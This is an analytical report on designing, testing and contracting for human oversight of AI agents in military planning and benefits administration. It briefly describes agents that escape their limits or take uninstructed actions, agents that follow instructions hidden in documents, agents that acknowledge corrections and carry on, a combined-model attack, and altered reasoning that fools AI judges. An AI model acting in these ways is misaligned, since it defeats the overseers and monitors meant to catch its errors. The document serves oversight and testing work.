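*A second, independent reviewer.* In the table, adding a second reviewer with the power to refuse proposals reduces the number wrongly approved from eight to three, but only because the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pairs of people in a simulated cockpit in 2000 and found them as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. Both members of each pair were looking at the same automation. At Minab, repeated reviews of the building reportedly left the database unchanged. A second reviewer is worth adding if they use a different source, do not see the first reviewer's decision and answer to a different supervisor. For the headquarters agent, this could be an officer who is given only a telephone and the list of facts common to all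 the plans.

*Protected authority to refuse.* Direct evidence is thin, but another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and a colleague gives indirect support. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same benefit. An office that ranks caseworkers by how many files they clear therefore trains them to approve. Protecting the authority to refuse means that a refusal takes effect at once, that a named superior must give written reasons to overrule it, and that nobody's appraisal suffers from the four in five refusals that turn out to be mistaken. This will be harder for a military staff, because a planner who holds back a course of action may be delaying a commander in a hurry.

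Tracking how often reviewers reject proposals is the cheapest remedy, but the rate is easy to misread. If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they must reject at least 1.2% of all proposals. A team that rejects 0.3% must be catching fewer, however careful it looks. A higher rate proves little, since reviewers may be rejecting sound proposals, so the agency should look at it together with the time spent per case and the errors found later on appeal. A quota would make the rate useless as a measure, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

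Training is less effective against errors of omission. In the cockpit experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced the errors they made by following bad directions, but not the errors they made when the system did not alert them to a problem. If the reports are right, the error at Minab was of the second kind.

### When human review may do harm

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. By relying on that oversight anyway, the policies make flawed or controversial systems look acceptable. A legislature that would never allow software to cut off benefits by itself may allow it once a caseworker signs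 each decision. If the system then does harm, the caseworker takes the blame instead of the officials who bought it.

The debate about Minab illustrates the concern. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that a person had made the final decision, though this was an assessment, not a finding. That may well be true, but it would not explain why a school was on the list or whether that person could have found out that it was. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the general point that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

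Oversight rules have a reasonable defence where a system is going into service anyway. Without them, agencies might well use the same software with nobody in a position to object. Even a weak reviewer stops some errors, and a named reviewer gives an appeal or an inquiry somewhere to begin. The defence fails where people accepted the system because they were promised review, and there Green's alternative is better. Green would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit that justification to public review and approval before adopting the system. The staffing calculation would be a good place to start, because an agency that cannot show where the 12 minutes will come from has not shown that its oversight works.

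The opposite criticism is that people make a better machine's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments as they appear, estimates a larger average loss of 0.35 standard deviations.

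In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. As models improve, cases in which a person makes things worse should become more common.

One answer is that these studies measure average performance, while a reviewer is usually there to prevent a particular kind of harm. In the detection example, review is worth having even though it nearly triples the number of mistakes, because the mistakes it adds are much less serious than those it removes. An agency can limit reviewers' powers so that their mistakes are mostly of the less serious kind. If caseworkers can refuse a suspension but cannot start one, their errors will mostly cost money that the agency can recover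 later. The Vincennes crew had no such limit, and rejecting the machine's answer led them to fire.

A machine that is better on average may still be worse in the cases that matter. The old figures for Maven fell by more than half in bad conditions, and an agent working from an outdated record will be confidently wrong however capable its model is. A person with another source of information has the advantage in such cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the person and machine together will then do better than the machine alone. For the benefits agent, this means sending reviewers the files that a telephone call could settle. If the agent is more accurate and the reviewer can only reread the same records, accuracy is a weak argument for review. The agency would then have to defend review on other grounds, such as the recipient's claim to have a person consider the case, which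 a reviewer with 2.7 minutes cannot meet either.

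## Testing people and agents together, before and after fielding

Even if the benefits agency sends its reviewers only the doubtful files, gives them 12 minutes for each and lets them telephone employers, it won't know whether they catch the agent's mistakes until it tests the reviewers and the agent together. It then has to explain why the results should also hold in the office.

### The assurance case

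Engineers set out that explanation in an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. Suppose the agency claims that its caseworkers stop at least 70% of wrongful suspensions, and its evidence is a trial in which they stopped 45 of 60. The engineers then have to explain why the trial resembles the office, with the same screen, similar staff, the same time for each file, and errors like those the agent makes. If the trial allowed 12 minutes a file and the office allows 2.7, the trial result doesn't support the claim, even though it is accurate.

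Richard and colleagues think the argument connecting test results to claims is the weak point for AI agents. A programme can make clear claims, produce plenty of test results and meet every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether the tests resemble the work. Richard and colleagues also separate testing from the decision to field a system. An official outside the test organisation usually makes that decision, weighing the evidence against operational need, cost and schedule.

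### What 240 testing practices take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined how far existing methods could support such arguments for agents in military command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what standard. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on.

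| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two proposals to reassign a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses its sources while it runs |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Someone adds a database or a subagent after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory carries over |
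| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour although the software version is the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as conditions change |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Each subagent's plan is sound, but the plans assume different timelines |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent is harder to predict and leaves less time to step in |

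Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models can be less safe in combination than alone. In one study that the review cites, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. Because this was a deliberate attack, the figures do not show how often a planning staff's agents would fail.

The review's conclusion is that testing cannot currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for military planning". It proposes ten narrower claims that better methods might support:

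- *Specification.* The agent has a bounded mission. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen.
- *Stability.* Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Authorised corrections reach every part of the system that relies on the old information, within the time the mission allows.
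- *Combination.* Testers have evidence about the whole group of agents as well as its members. They can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

The eighth assumption, about supervision, has no matching claims, which Richard and colleagues call the largest remaining gap. Any such claim would need studies of people, which the review did not cover. It would also depend on the results for stability, because testers have to know how well an agent performs before they can judge whether an operator relies on it too much.

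A programme need not wait for researchers to close this gap. It can measure how a particular group of reviewers performs with one version of an agent, as long as it treats the result as valid only for that version and those conditions. The review is limited because its interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Many of the methods it suggests also appear only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

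### A validation sequence

A programme can gather the evidence in six steps, starting with those that need the fewest people.

The first step is to set the limits of the mission. Developers of driverless cars declare an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which the car should work, and then sample test scenarios from it. The headquarters agent's domain would list the region, kinds of plan, databases and force size. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is much harder to specify than a road, partly because an adversary is trying to change it. Testers should therefore also give the agent requests just outside its limits and see whether it stops.

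Next, testers examine the steps an agent took, called its trajectory, as well as its answer. The benefits agent might correctly propose suspending an ineligible person's benefits, but base the decision on a stranger's wages. A test that marks only the answer would pass it. Ordinary software can check the log for some faults, such as a search of a relative's records. With several agents, testers can also insert a known error into one subagent's output, such as a false report that the bridge is open, and trace its effect on the finished plans.

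An AI model can read long trajectories more cheaply than a person can, but it is a poor final judge. The review cites a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. People should therefore mark a sample of trajectories themselves and use the AI judge mainly to find others to check more closely.

The third step is to repeat runs with the same task, model, tools and starting memory. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed five times in a row only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Two agents with the same 80% average success rate can also differ in important ways. One might always fail the same fifth of the tasks, while the other fails any task one time in five. Reviewers can learn where the first agent is weak, but they have to check everything the second one does.

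Before running a full trial, the programme should test the interface with a few real users. It can ask them to find the date of the bridge report, explain what the agent is doing, stop the agent and confirm that it has stopped. There is no point in adding time pressure until planners can do these things in a quiet room.

The fifth step is the team trial, and the last is to field the agent in stages. At first it can run alongside the existing process without affecting anyone, then handle a small share of cases, then more. Officials should write down in advance which results would allow the next stage and which would send the agent back a stage.

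### Which Pentagon test rules apply

The most relevant rulebook, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets procedures for operational testing (testing under realistic conditions of use) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It excludes most current agents because it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. The headquarters agent is built on a language model, so the manual does not cover it. The manual also includes instructions for testers to prepare for hallucinations, even though these are mostly a problem of generative AI.

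The more general rules still apply. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of everything the department buys through its acquisition system. It replaced the operational testing part of an older instruction, DoDI 5000.89. The rest of the older instruction was still in use in February 2026, when the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) relied on it for tests during development. In July 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still listed the newer instruction and its five manuals, including the one on AI. A programme should check the department's directives website for later changes.

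These rules cover systems the department acquires. An agent that a major builds in an afternoon on GenAI.mil probably has no programme manager or test plan of its own.

The department also publishes advisory guidebooks, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) and one for autonomous systems, issued in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). The office responsible for developmental testing acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging.

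Human systems integration fits a system to the people who operate, maintain and support it. The AI test manual points to a separate instruction on this, DoDI 5000.95, for planning simulations. An extract on human systems integration from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) called for representative users, from operators to the help desk, in operational cyber tests. The newer instruction has replaced that part, but the list is still a good reminder of whom to include in a trial.

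A programme can follow the AI manual voluntarily. The table matches it to the six steps.

| Step | Closest provision in the AI test manual | What an agent programme has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the mission | Define the operational space and collect evidence across it | The sources and tools the agent may choose |
| Test trajectories | Test the model together with other components and record emergent behaviour | Standards for judging each step of a run |
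| Repeat runs | Allow for different models emerging from repeated training | Variation between runs of the same model |
| Test the interface | Evaluate usability and whether users can predict and interpret the system | Whether users can find the evidence about a case |
| Run the team trial | Evaluate whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Planted errors, a sample size and a pass mark |
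| Field in stages | Monitor the system, set criteria for retesting and be able to return to an earlier version | Limits on memory that changes between versions |

These additions belong in the master test plan, because the manual already requires it to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers also need to join early enough to affect the design. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapon testing policy, including involving testers early and getting continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven of them.

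### Designing the team trial

CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, observes that technical measures may not correlate with operational performance. Good model scores are therefore not enough, and the trial should compare the person alone, the agent alone, and the two together. If the two together do no better than the agent alone, the reviewer is not improving accuracy. If they do worse than the person alone, the agent is misleading people.

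The trial needs two sets of files. The first, used in all three conditions, is a random sample of ordinary cases for which senior staff have already settled the right answer. The second contains planted errors and is used to measure how many of them reviewers catch when they work with the agent. The second set cannot be used to compare the three conditions because the agent is wrong on every planted error by design, which would make it look worse than it is.

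For the benefits agent, the second set could have 1,200 files, 60 with a planted error and the rest with a correct proposal. Twenty caseworkers would each review 60 files, including three with errors. At 12 minutes a file, this takes 240 hours in total, or 12 hours each. If only 2% of proposals were wrong, as in the earlier example, the trial would need 3,000 files and 600 hours to include 60 errors. An agency may reasonably accept the smaller trial, but people notice errors more easily when errors are common, so it will probably overstate how well reviewers catch them in normal work.

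People who did not build the agent should write the planted errors and keep them from the vendor. The Pentagon's AI manual applies the same principle to its independent test data. The errors should be based on mistakes the agency has found in audits and appeals, and include omissions as well as things the agent gets wrong. Some should be impossible to find from the screen alone. For example, a caseworker might discover an error only by telephoning the employer, played by a member of the test staff, who explains that the warehouse employee is a different Anna Martin. Some of the correct files should look slightly odd too, or reviewers will soon learn to recognise the ones with planted errors.

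Reviewers should have the same time per file, interruptions and queue in the trial as at work. If the office expects busy weeks, half the sessions could run at 2.7 minutes a file. Each reviewer should work both with and without the agent, on different files, and half the reviewers should start without it so that practice does not favour either condition. The agency can tell reviewers that the trial includes faults, but not how many or what kind.

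A planning staff cannot review 1,200 campaign plans, so testers might evaluate the headquarters agent by running a two-day exercise with each of 12 planning teams. They would put the outdated bridge report into the supply data, let the agent draft its three courses of action, and have someone play the engineer who knows the bridge is down. They could also use short extracts from many plans to test separately how well people check common facts.

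### The measures and what they can prove

The most important measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 60, the observed rate is 75%, but a second trial would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard method, the Wilson interval, estimates the range of true rates that fit the result. With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.735

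margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.107

The interval therefore runs from about 63% to 84%. The agency claimed a rate of at least 70%, so the trial has not established the claim, even though the observed rate was 75%. Four times as many errors with the same catch rate (180 of 240) would narrow the interval to between 69% and 80%, with the lower end still just below 70%. If nine of the 12 planning teams found the bridge error, the interval would run from 47% to 91%.

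These calculations treat each error as an independent test, but a careless reviewer tends to miss several. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, sixty errors spread evenly over 20 reviewers carry about as much information as 43 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.4). If three reviewers saw 20 errors each, the figure would be about 12 (60 ÷ 4.8). Recruiting more reviewers is usually better than giving a few reviewers more files.

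A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Reviewers who miss 1% of errors still have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so no misses in 300 shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. The tests need to differ, because 300 repeats of one scenario mostly show how reviewers handle that scenario.

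The second measure is how often reviewers reject correct proposals. If they reject 57 of the 1,140 correct proposals, the rate is 5%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 6%. This measure is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on caught errors.

Takeover time matters when the agent is already acting or a plan has a deadline. Testers should measure it from when evidence of the fault first becomes available until the person has put things right or has a workable alternative. The results must include people who never take over. If nine planning teams found the bridge error in a median of 25 minutes and three never found it, reporting only that median would be misleading. If the convoy leaves after an hour, the useful figure is the share of all 12 teams that had changed the plan by then.

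### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are a series of experiments that compare battle managers with and without AI. In the first, operators worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. Any improvement with the prototypes may come partly from practice, because operators used them second.

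In the DASH 2 experiment in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a military team built software to recommend the best available weapon system for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

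Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. That is around 300 per problem and 100 a minute, so the operators must have relied on the software's ranking for nearly all of them.

A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The developers tested their software in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the operators and improving the tools as they went. This is a good way to develop software, but operators in a war will not have the developers beside them. One participant noted that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Another welcomed suggestions that used other services' equipment, but said he lacked the training to make full use of it. He might also struggle to tell when such a suggestion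 was wrong.

In DASH 3, people and software drew up whole courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the service's own account, reports that 97% of the best software entry's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and don't include a score for people and software working together.

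The account does not state how many plans the judges assessed. If 97% means 32 out of 33, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%; if it means 291 out of 300, from 94% to 98%. The same problem affects the statement that the team "didn't observe hallucinations", because its value depends on how many outputs people checked and how closely.

None of these accounts mentions planted errors or reports the share of bad recommendations that operators caught, the share of good ones they rejected, or how long they took to take over. The Air Force's human performance researchers did collect data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so some of these figures may exist but be unpublished. A further event in July 2026 compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and displayed measurements during the trials. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*,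 Henley's account for the service, gives no figures on caught errors either.

The experiments were meant to develop useful tools quickly, and nothing suggests they failed. But they provide evidence about speed and the quality of options, and officials should not cite them to show that operators will reject a bad option. The Air Force could test that fairly easily. In DASH 3, staff introduced bad weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. They could tell the operators but not the software about such a closure, then count how many operators reject a plan that still uses the airfield.

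### When the evidence goes out of date

An agent's memory can make trial results out of date even without a software update. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of a naval operation. It passes its own past inferences to the next watch along with the observations, and no rule triggers a new test.

The Pentagon's AI manual requires programmes to set criteria for testing again after fielding. For an agent, suitable triggers would include:

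- a new model, tool, data source or type of task
- memory older or larger than in the trial
- a change to the review screen, or less time for each case
- a rise in errors found through audits and appeals
- a serious incident or near miss

An agency need not repeat the whole trial after a minor change. US medical device regulators let manufacturers describe certain future changes and get them approved along with the device. An agency could similarly decide beforehand which tests each kind of change requires, such as fresh trajectory tests for a new data source or another team trial for a new screen.

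To detect gradual changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved and giving it and the live version the same sample of live work. Suppose two runs of the frozen benefits agent normally disagree on 3% of files. If the live version has not changed, it should disagree with the frozen one on about six of 200 files a week. Chance alone would produce 14 or more disagreements in fewer than one week in 200, so the agency would have reason to investigate a count that high. The method cannot detect a change in the outside world that misleads both versions, and it stops working if the vendor withdraws the old model.

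Nobody has yet established how much change should trigger a retest, so an expiry date is also useful. The agency might accept the trial's results for six months or until a trigger occurs, whichever comes first, and name an official to renew that acceptance. If the official does nothing, the agent should return to an earlier stage of fielding, because otherwise a busy office will let the date pass.

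Corrections need testing too. If a planner tells the headquarters agent that the bridge is down, the old report may remain in a subagent's memory or in an earlier summary. Testers can make such a correction and then search every later draft for mentions of the bridge that still rely on the old report.

To make it possible to investigate all this, logs should record the model version, the sources and memory the agent used, every tool's response, what the reviewer's screen showed, how long the reviewer had it open, and the reason for any rejection. If the log includes the responses from outside systems, engineers can replay a run and change one item at a time. Engineers also need to know where each item in memory came from, which the system has to record when it creates the item. Richard and colleagues find that few systems record this.

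The reviewers change as well, and may get worse at a task they rarely do without help. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall, and reviewing benefits files is very different work. But an agency can check for the same effect by repeating the person-alone part of its trial every year. Giving caseworkers a few files a week without the agent would keep them in practice in case the agency has to switch it off.

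### Scoring control while the agent runs

Trials take place occasionally, and some researchers want a continuous measure. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes six measures for military agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how well the agent's reading of an instruction matches what the operator meant
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator intended
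- how closely its confidence in key assessments matches the operator's
- how much remains of a fixed budget for irreversible actions
- how recently the operator and agent confirmed their shared picture
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, software outside the agent restricts it to reversible actions, and below 0.2 the agent cannot act autonomously.

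Measuring the effect of corrections is useful because an agent can acknowledge an order and carry on much as before. But the proposed pass marks need care. If a planner tells the headquarters agent to stop using the bridge in all three plans and it complies in two, the ratio is 0.67. That passes the 0.6 threshold for a moderate correction, even though one plan still sends fuel across a broken bridge.

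The score has a more serious weakness as a measure of oversight. An operator who believes everything the agent reports will match its confidence perfectly, so automation bias raises the score. If the staff and the software both rely on an outdated database entry, the score will show no disagreement. None of the six measures counts the errors a person catches.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission of eight surveillance drones, but the arithmetic is inconsistent. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 becomes a score of 0.92. Later, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a different target. With the original target, the overall score would then be 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the threshold of a much stricter level of control. At the end, the overall score recovers to 0.86, although the irreversible-action measure last stood at 0.71. The overall score is the lowest of the six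 measures, so it could reach 0.86 only if the commander had topped up the budget, which is not part of the story.

The thresholds also conflict. Using just over 40% of the irreversible-action budget is enough to put the agents under restrictions, yet the separate alert for that measure does not sound until they have used more than 70%. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration with real data, that they add to the operator's workload, and that an enemy could feed in false data to lower the score and force the agents to stop. For now, a programme could use the correction and budget measures as alarms, and rely on planted errors to learn whether people are catching mistakes.

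### Incidents and near misses

In October 2026, three US agencies published advice on what to do when an agent escapes its limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) refers to AI as super intelligence, or SI, the name federal documents have used for AI in general since an executive order of 29 September. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages:

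- *Prepare.* Build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- *Detect.* Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors themselves.
- *Respond.* Collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- *Recover.* Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes.
- *Report.* Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

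The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the three agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them. Deploying organisations could easily apply much of it. For example, it recommends drills, and a benefits office could hold one in which staff have to stop the agent, find every payment it affected that morning and continue the work by hand.

The definitions carry over less well. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent follows them, the action counts as instructed, so the definition excludes it. The definition also excludes the most common danger in the two hypothetical cases, in which the agent makes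 a mistake while doing its job and a person approves it. An agency that logged only control incidents could therefore stop hundreds of innocent people's benefits without logging any of those errors.

The agency therefore needs its own category for failures of review, including near misses, where a second check or luck caught an error that the first reviewer had approved. Each one can provide a realistic error to plant in the next trial. Federal guidance is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, lists monitoring, evidence collection and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Until that division is settled, an agency should agree with its vendor in advance who keeps the logs, who can stop the agent and who tells the people it has harmed.

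## Turning oversight into design standards and contract terms for federal programmes

M-25-21 and Directive 3000.09 set rules for officials, but a software vendor usually owes the government little beyond what its contract specifies. An agency can therefore require a vendor to keep logs or stop an agent on demand only if the contract includes those duties. Several groups rewrite the requirement for human review as it moves from policy to a working system, and any of them can leave it out.

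### From policy text to audit

| Step | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How human review gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The White House, the Office of Management and Budget or a department's leaders | Officials | The text calls for "suitable" or "appropriate" oversight and gives no measure |
| Technical standard | NIST, a military standards office or an international body | Nobody, until a policy or contract cites it | The programme adopts a security standard and assumes that it covers review |
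| Programme requirement | The programme office, with users and engineers | The programme's own staff | Nobody turns the principle into a permission, a time or a number |
| Contract clause | The contracting officer and lawyers | The supplier and the agency | The clause repeats the policy, or the supplier's standard terms replace it |
| Acceptance test | The programme's testers | The supplier, if payment depends on passing | Testers check that an "approve" button exists |
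| Audit | An inspector general or GAO | Nobody directly, though the agency has to respond | Auditors find complete paperwork and no record of what reviewers saw |

For the benefits agent, M-25-21 requires "suitable" oversight. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs civilian agencies to write contract terms that let them meet the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but leaves the wording on human review to each agency.

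Most of the damage to oversight probably happens in the programme requirements. For an audit published in October 2026, GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the department's own tenets for responsible AI. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, but the policy behind those tenets was already about five years old.

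How an agency buys also affects what it can ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes trade-offs between agency-directed and vendor-driven purchases. An agency that directs the design can specify an approval gate, but one that buys a finished product may have to accept the vendor's interface and build the gate itself. The Pentagon buys a good deal of new technology through prototype agreements called other transactions, which fall outside most ordinary procurement rules, so the parties have to negotiate almost every protection.

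An agency may be unable to enforce a requirement that nobody tested before acceptance. Under the government's standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or other exceptions in the contract. If the benefits agency accepts a screen that hides the dates of wage reports, the agency will probably have to pay for the fix.

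### Replacing "a human shall remain in the loop"

Suppose the benefits agency's contract states that "a human shall remain in the loop". The supplier could argue that it complies if one supervisor approves 400 suspensions with a single click, or if the agent acts unless someone objects within ten minutes. The clause does not specify which action it covers, who must oversee it or what evidence is required, so a tester cannot check compliance.

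The replacement below is invented, and its numbers come from the earlier examples.

| Contract text | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| The agent shall hold no credential that can stop, reduce or delay a payment. | Testers take over the agent's account and try every route they can find to stop 50 payments. All 50 go out. |
| The approval service shall release a suspension only after a trained caseworker approves that person, amount, date and evidence. Any change cancels the approval. | Testers change one detail after each of 100 approvals. The service blocks all 100. |
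| A request that nobody answers within two working days shall expire, and the payment shall continue. | Testers ignore 50 requests. All 50 payments go out. |
| The service shall offer each caseworker no more than 30 proposals a day. | Testers submit 400 proposals to a team of three. The service offers 90 and holds the rest. |
| After a stop command, no new suspension shall reach the payment system for more than ten seconds. | Testers stop the agent 20 times under full load and read the payment system's own log. |
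| Caseworkers using the delivered screen shall catch at least 70% of planted errors and refuse no more than 8% of correct proposals. | In a trial with 240 planted errors, the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate is at least 70%. |
| The supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any change of model and deliver logs that the agency can read without the supplier's software. | An auditor reconstructs ten randomly chosen decisions without the supplier's help. |

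Engineers could run most of these tests in a few days, but the trial of caseworkers would take 960 hours of staff time, assuming as before that one file in 20 contains an error and each file takes 12 minutes. To pass, the caseworkers would have to catch at least 182 of the 240 errors if each error counts as an independent test, or at least 185 if each caseworker sees three errors and results from the same caseworker correlate at 0.2.

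Suppliers will reasonably object to that line because they cannot control how carefully government employees read. A supplier that lost money because caseworkers were tired would also want the trial to use the easiest possible errors. One way to divide the risk is to make the supplier responsible for the software and the agency responsible for staffing and training. If the trial fails, the agency does not deploy the agent, and the supplier has to revise the screen and support a second trial at a price agreed beforehand.

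Exact clauses can also be too narrow. A supplier might comply with every line in the table and still deliver an agent that marks someone's file in a way that leads another office to stop their payment. In that case, the agency could rely on a statement of purpose above the table, such as "no one shall lose a payment until a caseworker has judged their case". Putting the numbers in an annex lets the agency revise them as models change without renegotiating the whole contract.

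For the headquarters agent, the clause could cover the planner's release of each draft. Before that release, the software would have to list the facts common to all the plans, with each fact's source and age. In the acceptance test, testers would plant the outdated bridge report and check that it appears on the list.

### NIST's voluntary work on agents

Early in 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury expected it to cover security controls, identity, testing, and how agents from different vendors work together. The centre also asked the public how to secure agents, including through human supervision and rules for escalating problems to a person. NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to authenticate agents and limit what they may do. All comment periods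 closed by 2 April.

None of it is binding, although Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what agencies later ask for when they buy. The identity work was still at an early stage in the autumn. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

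Identity is useful for oversight because the payment system must distinguish a caseworker from an agent. If the agent works through the caseworker's account, the first two clauses in the contract table are impossible to enforce. But an identity system can prove only that a particular caseworker pressed the button, not that she opened the wage report.

NIST has also been developing control overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's August 2025 plan included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. A programme should check whether an overlay is still a draft before citing it in a contract.

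The underlying catalogue does include a control called dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a specified action. Its guidance suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. This is sensible, but it does little to stop two honest approvers from making the same mistake when both rely on the same screen.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. It sets no minimum for how well reviewers must catch errors, so an agency could follow it and still have caseworkers who miss most of them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's advice leaves people affected by an agent's mistakes dangerously exposed.

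### Military and international design standards

The Pentagon has older standards that deal with people directly. MIL-STD-46855 sets out how to do human engineering on a programme, in which engineers analyse what the system must do, divide the functions between people and machines, study the critical tasks and estimate the workload. The calculation that the benefits team had 2.7 minutes per proposal is a crude workload analysis. MIL-STD-1472 gives the design criteria for displays, controls, alarms and workspaces. These can make a review screen readable, but they were not written for software that writes its own account of the evidence.

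MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard the Pentagon issued in 2012, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. From most to least preferred, they are designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, adding warnings, and relying on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. Denying an agent access to the payment system is therefore among the strongest safeguards, while telling a reviewer to check its work is among the weakest.

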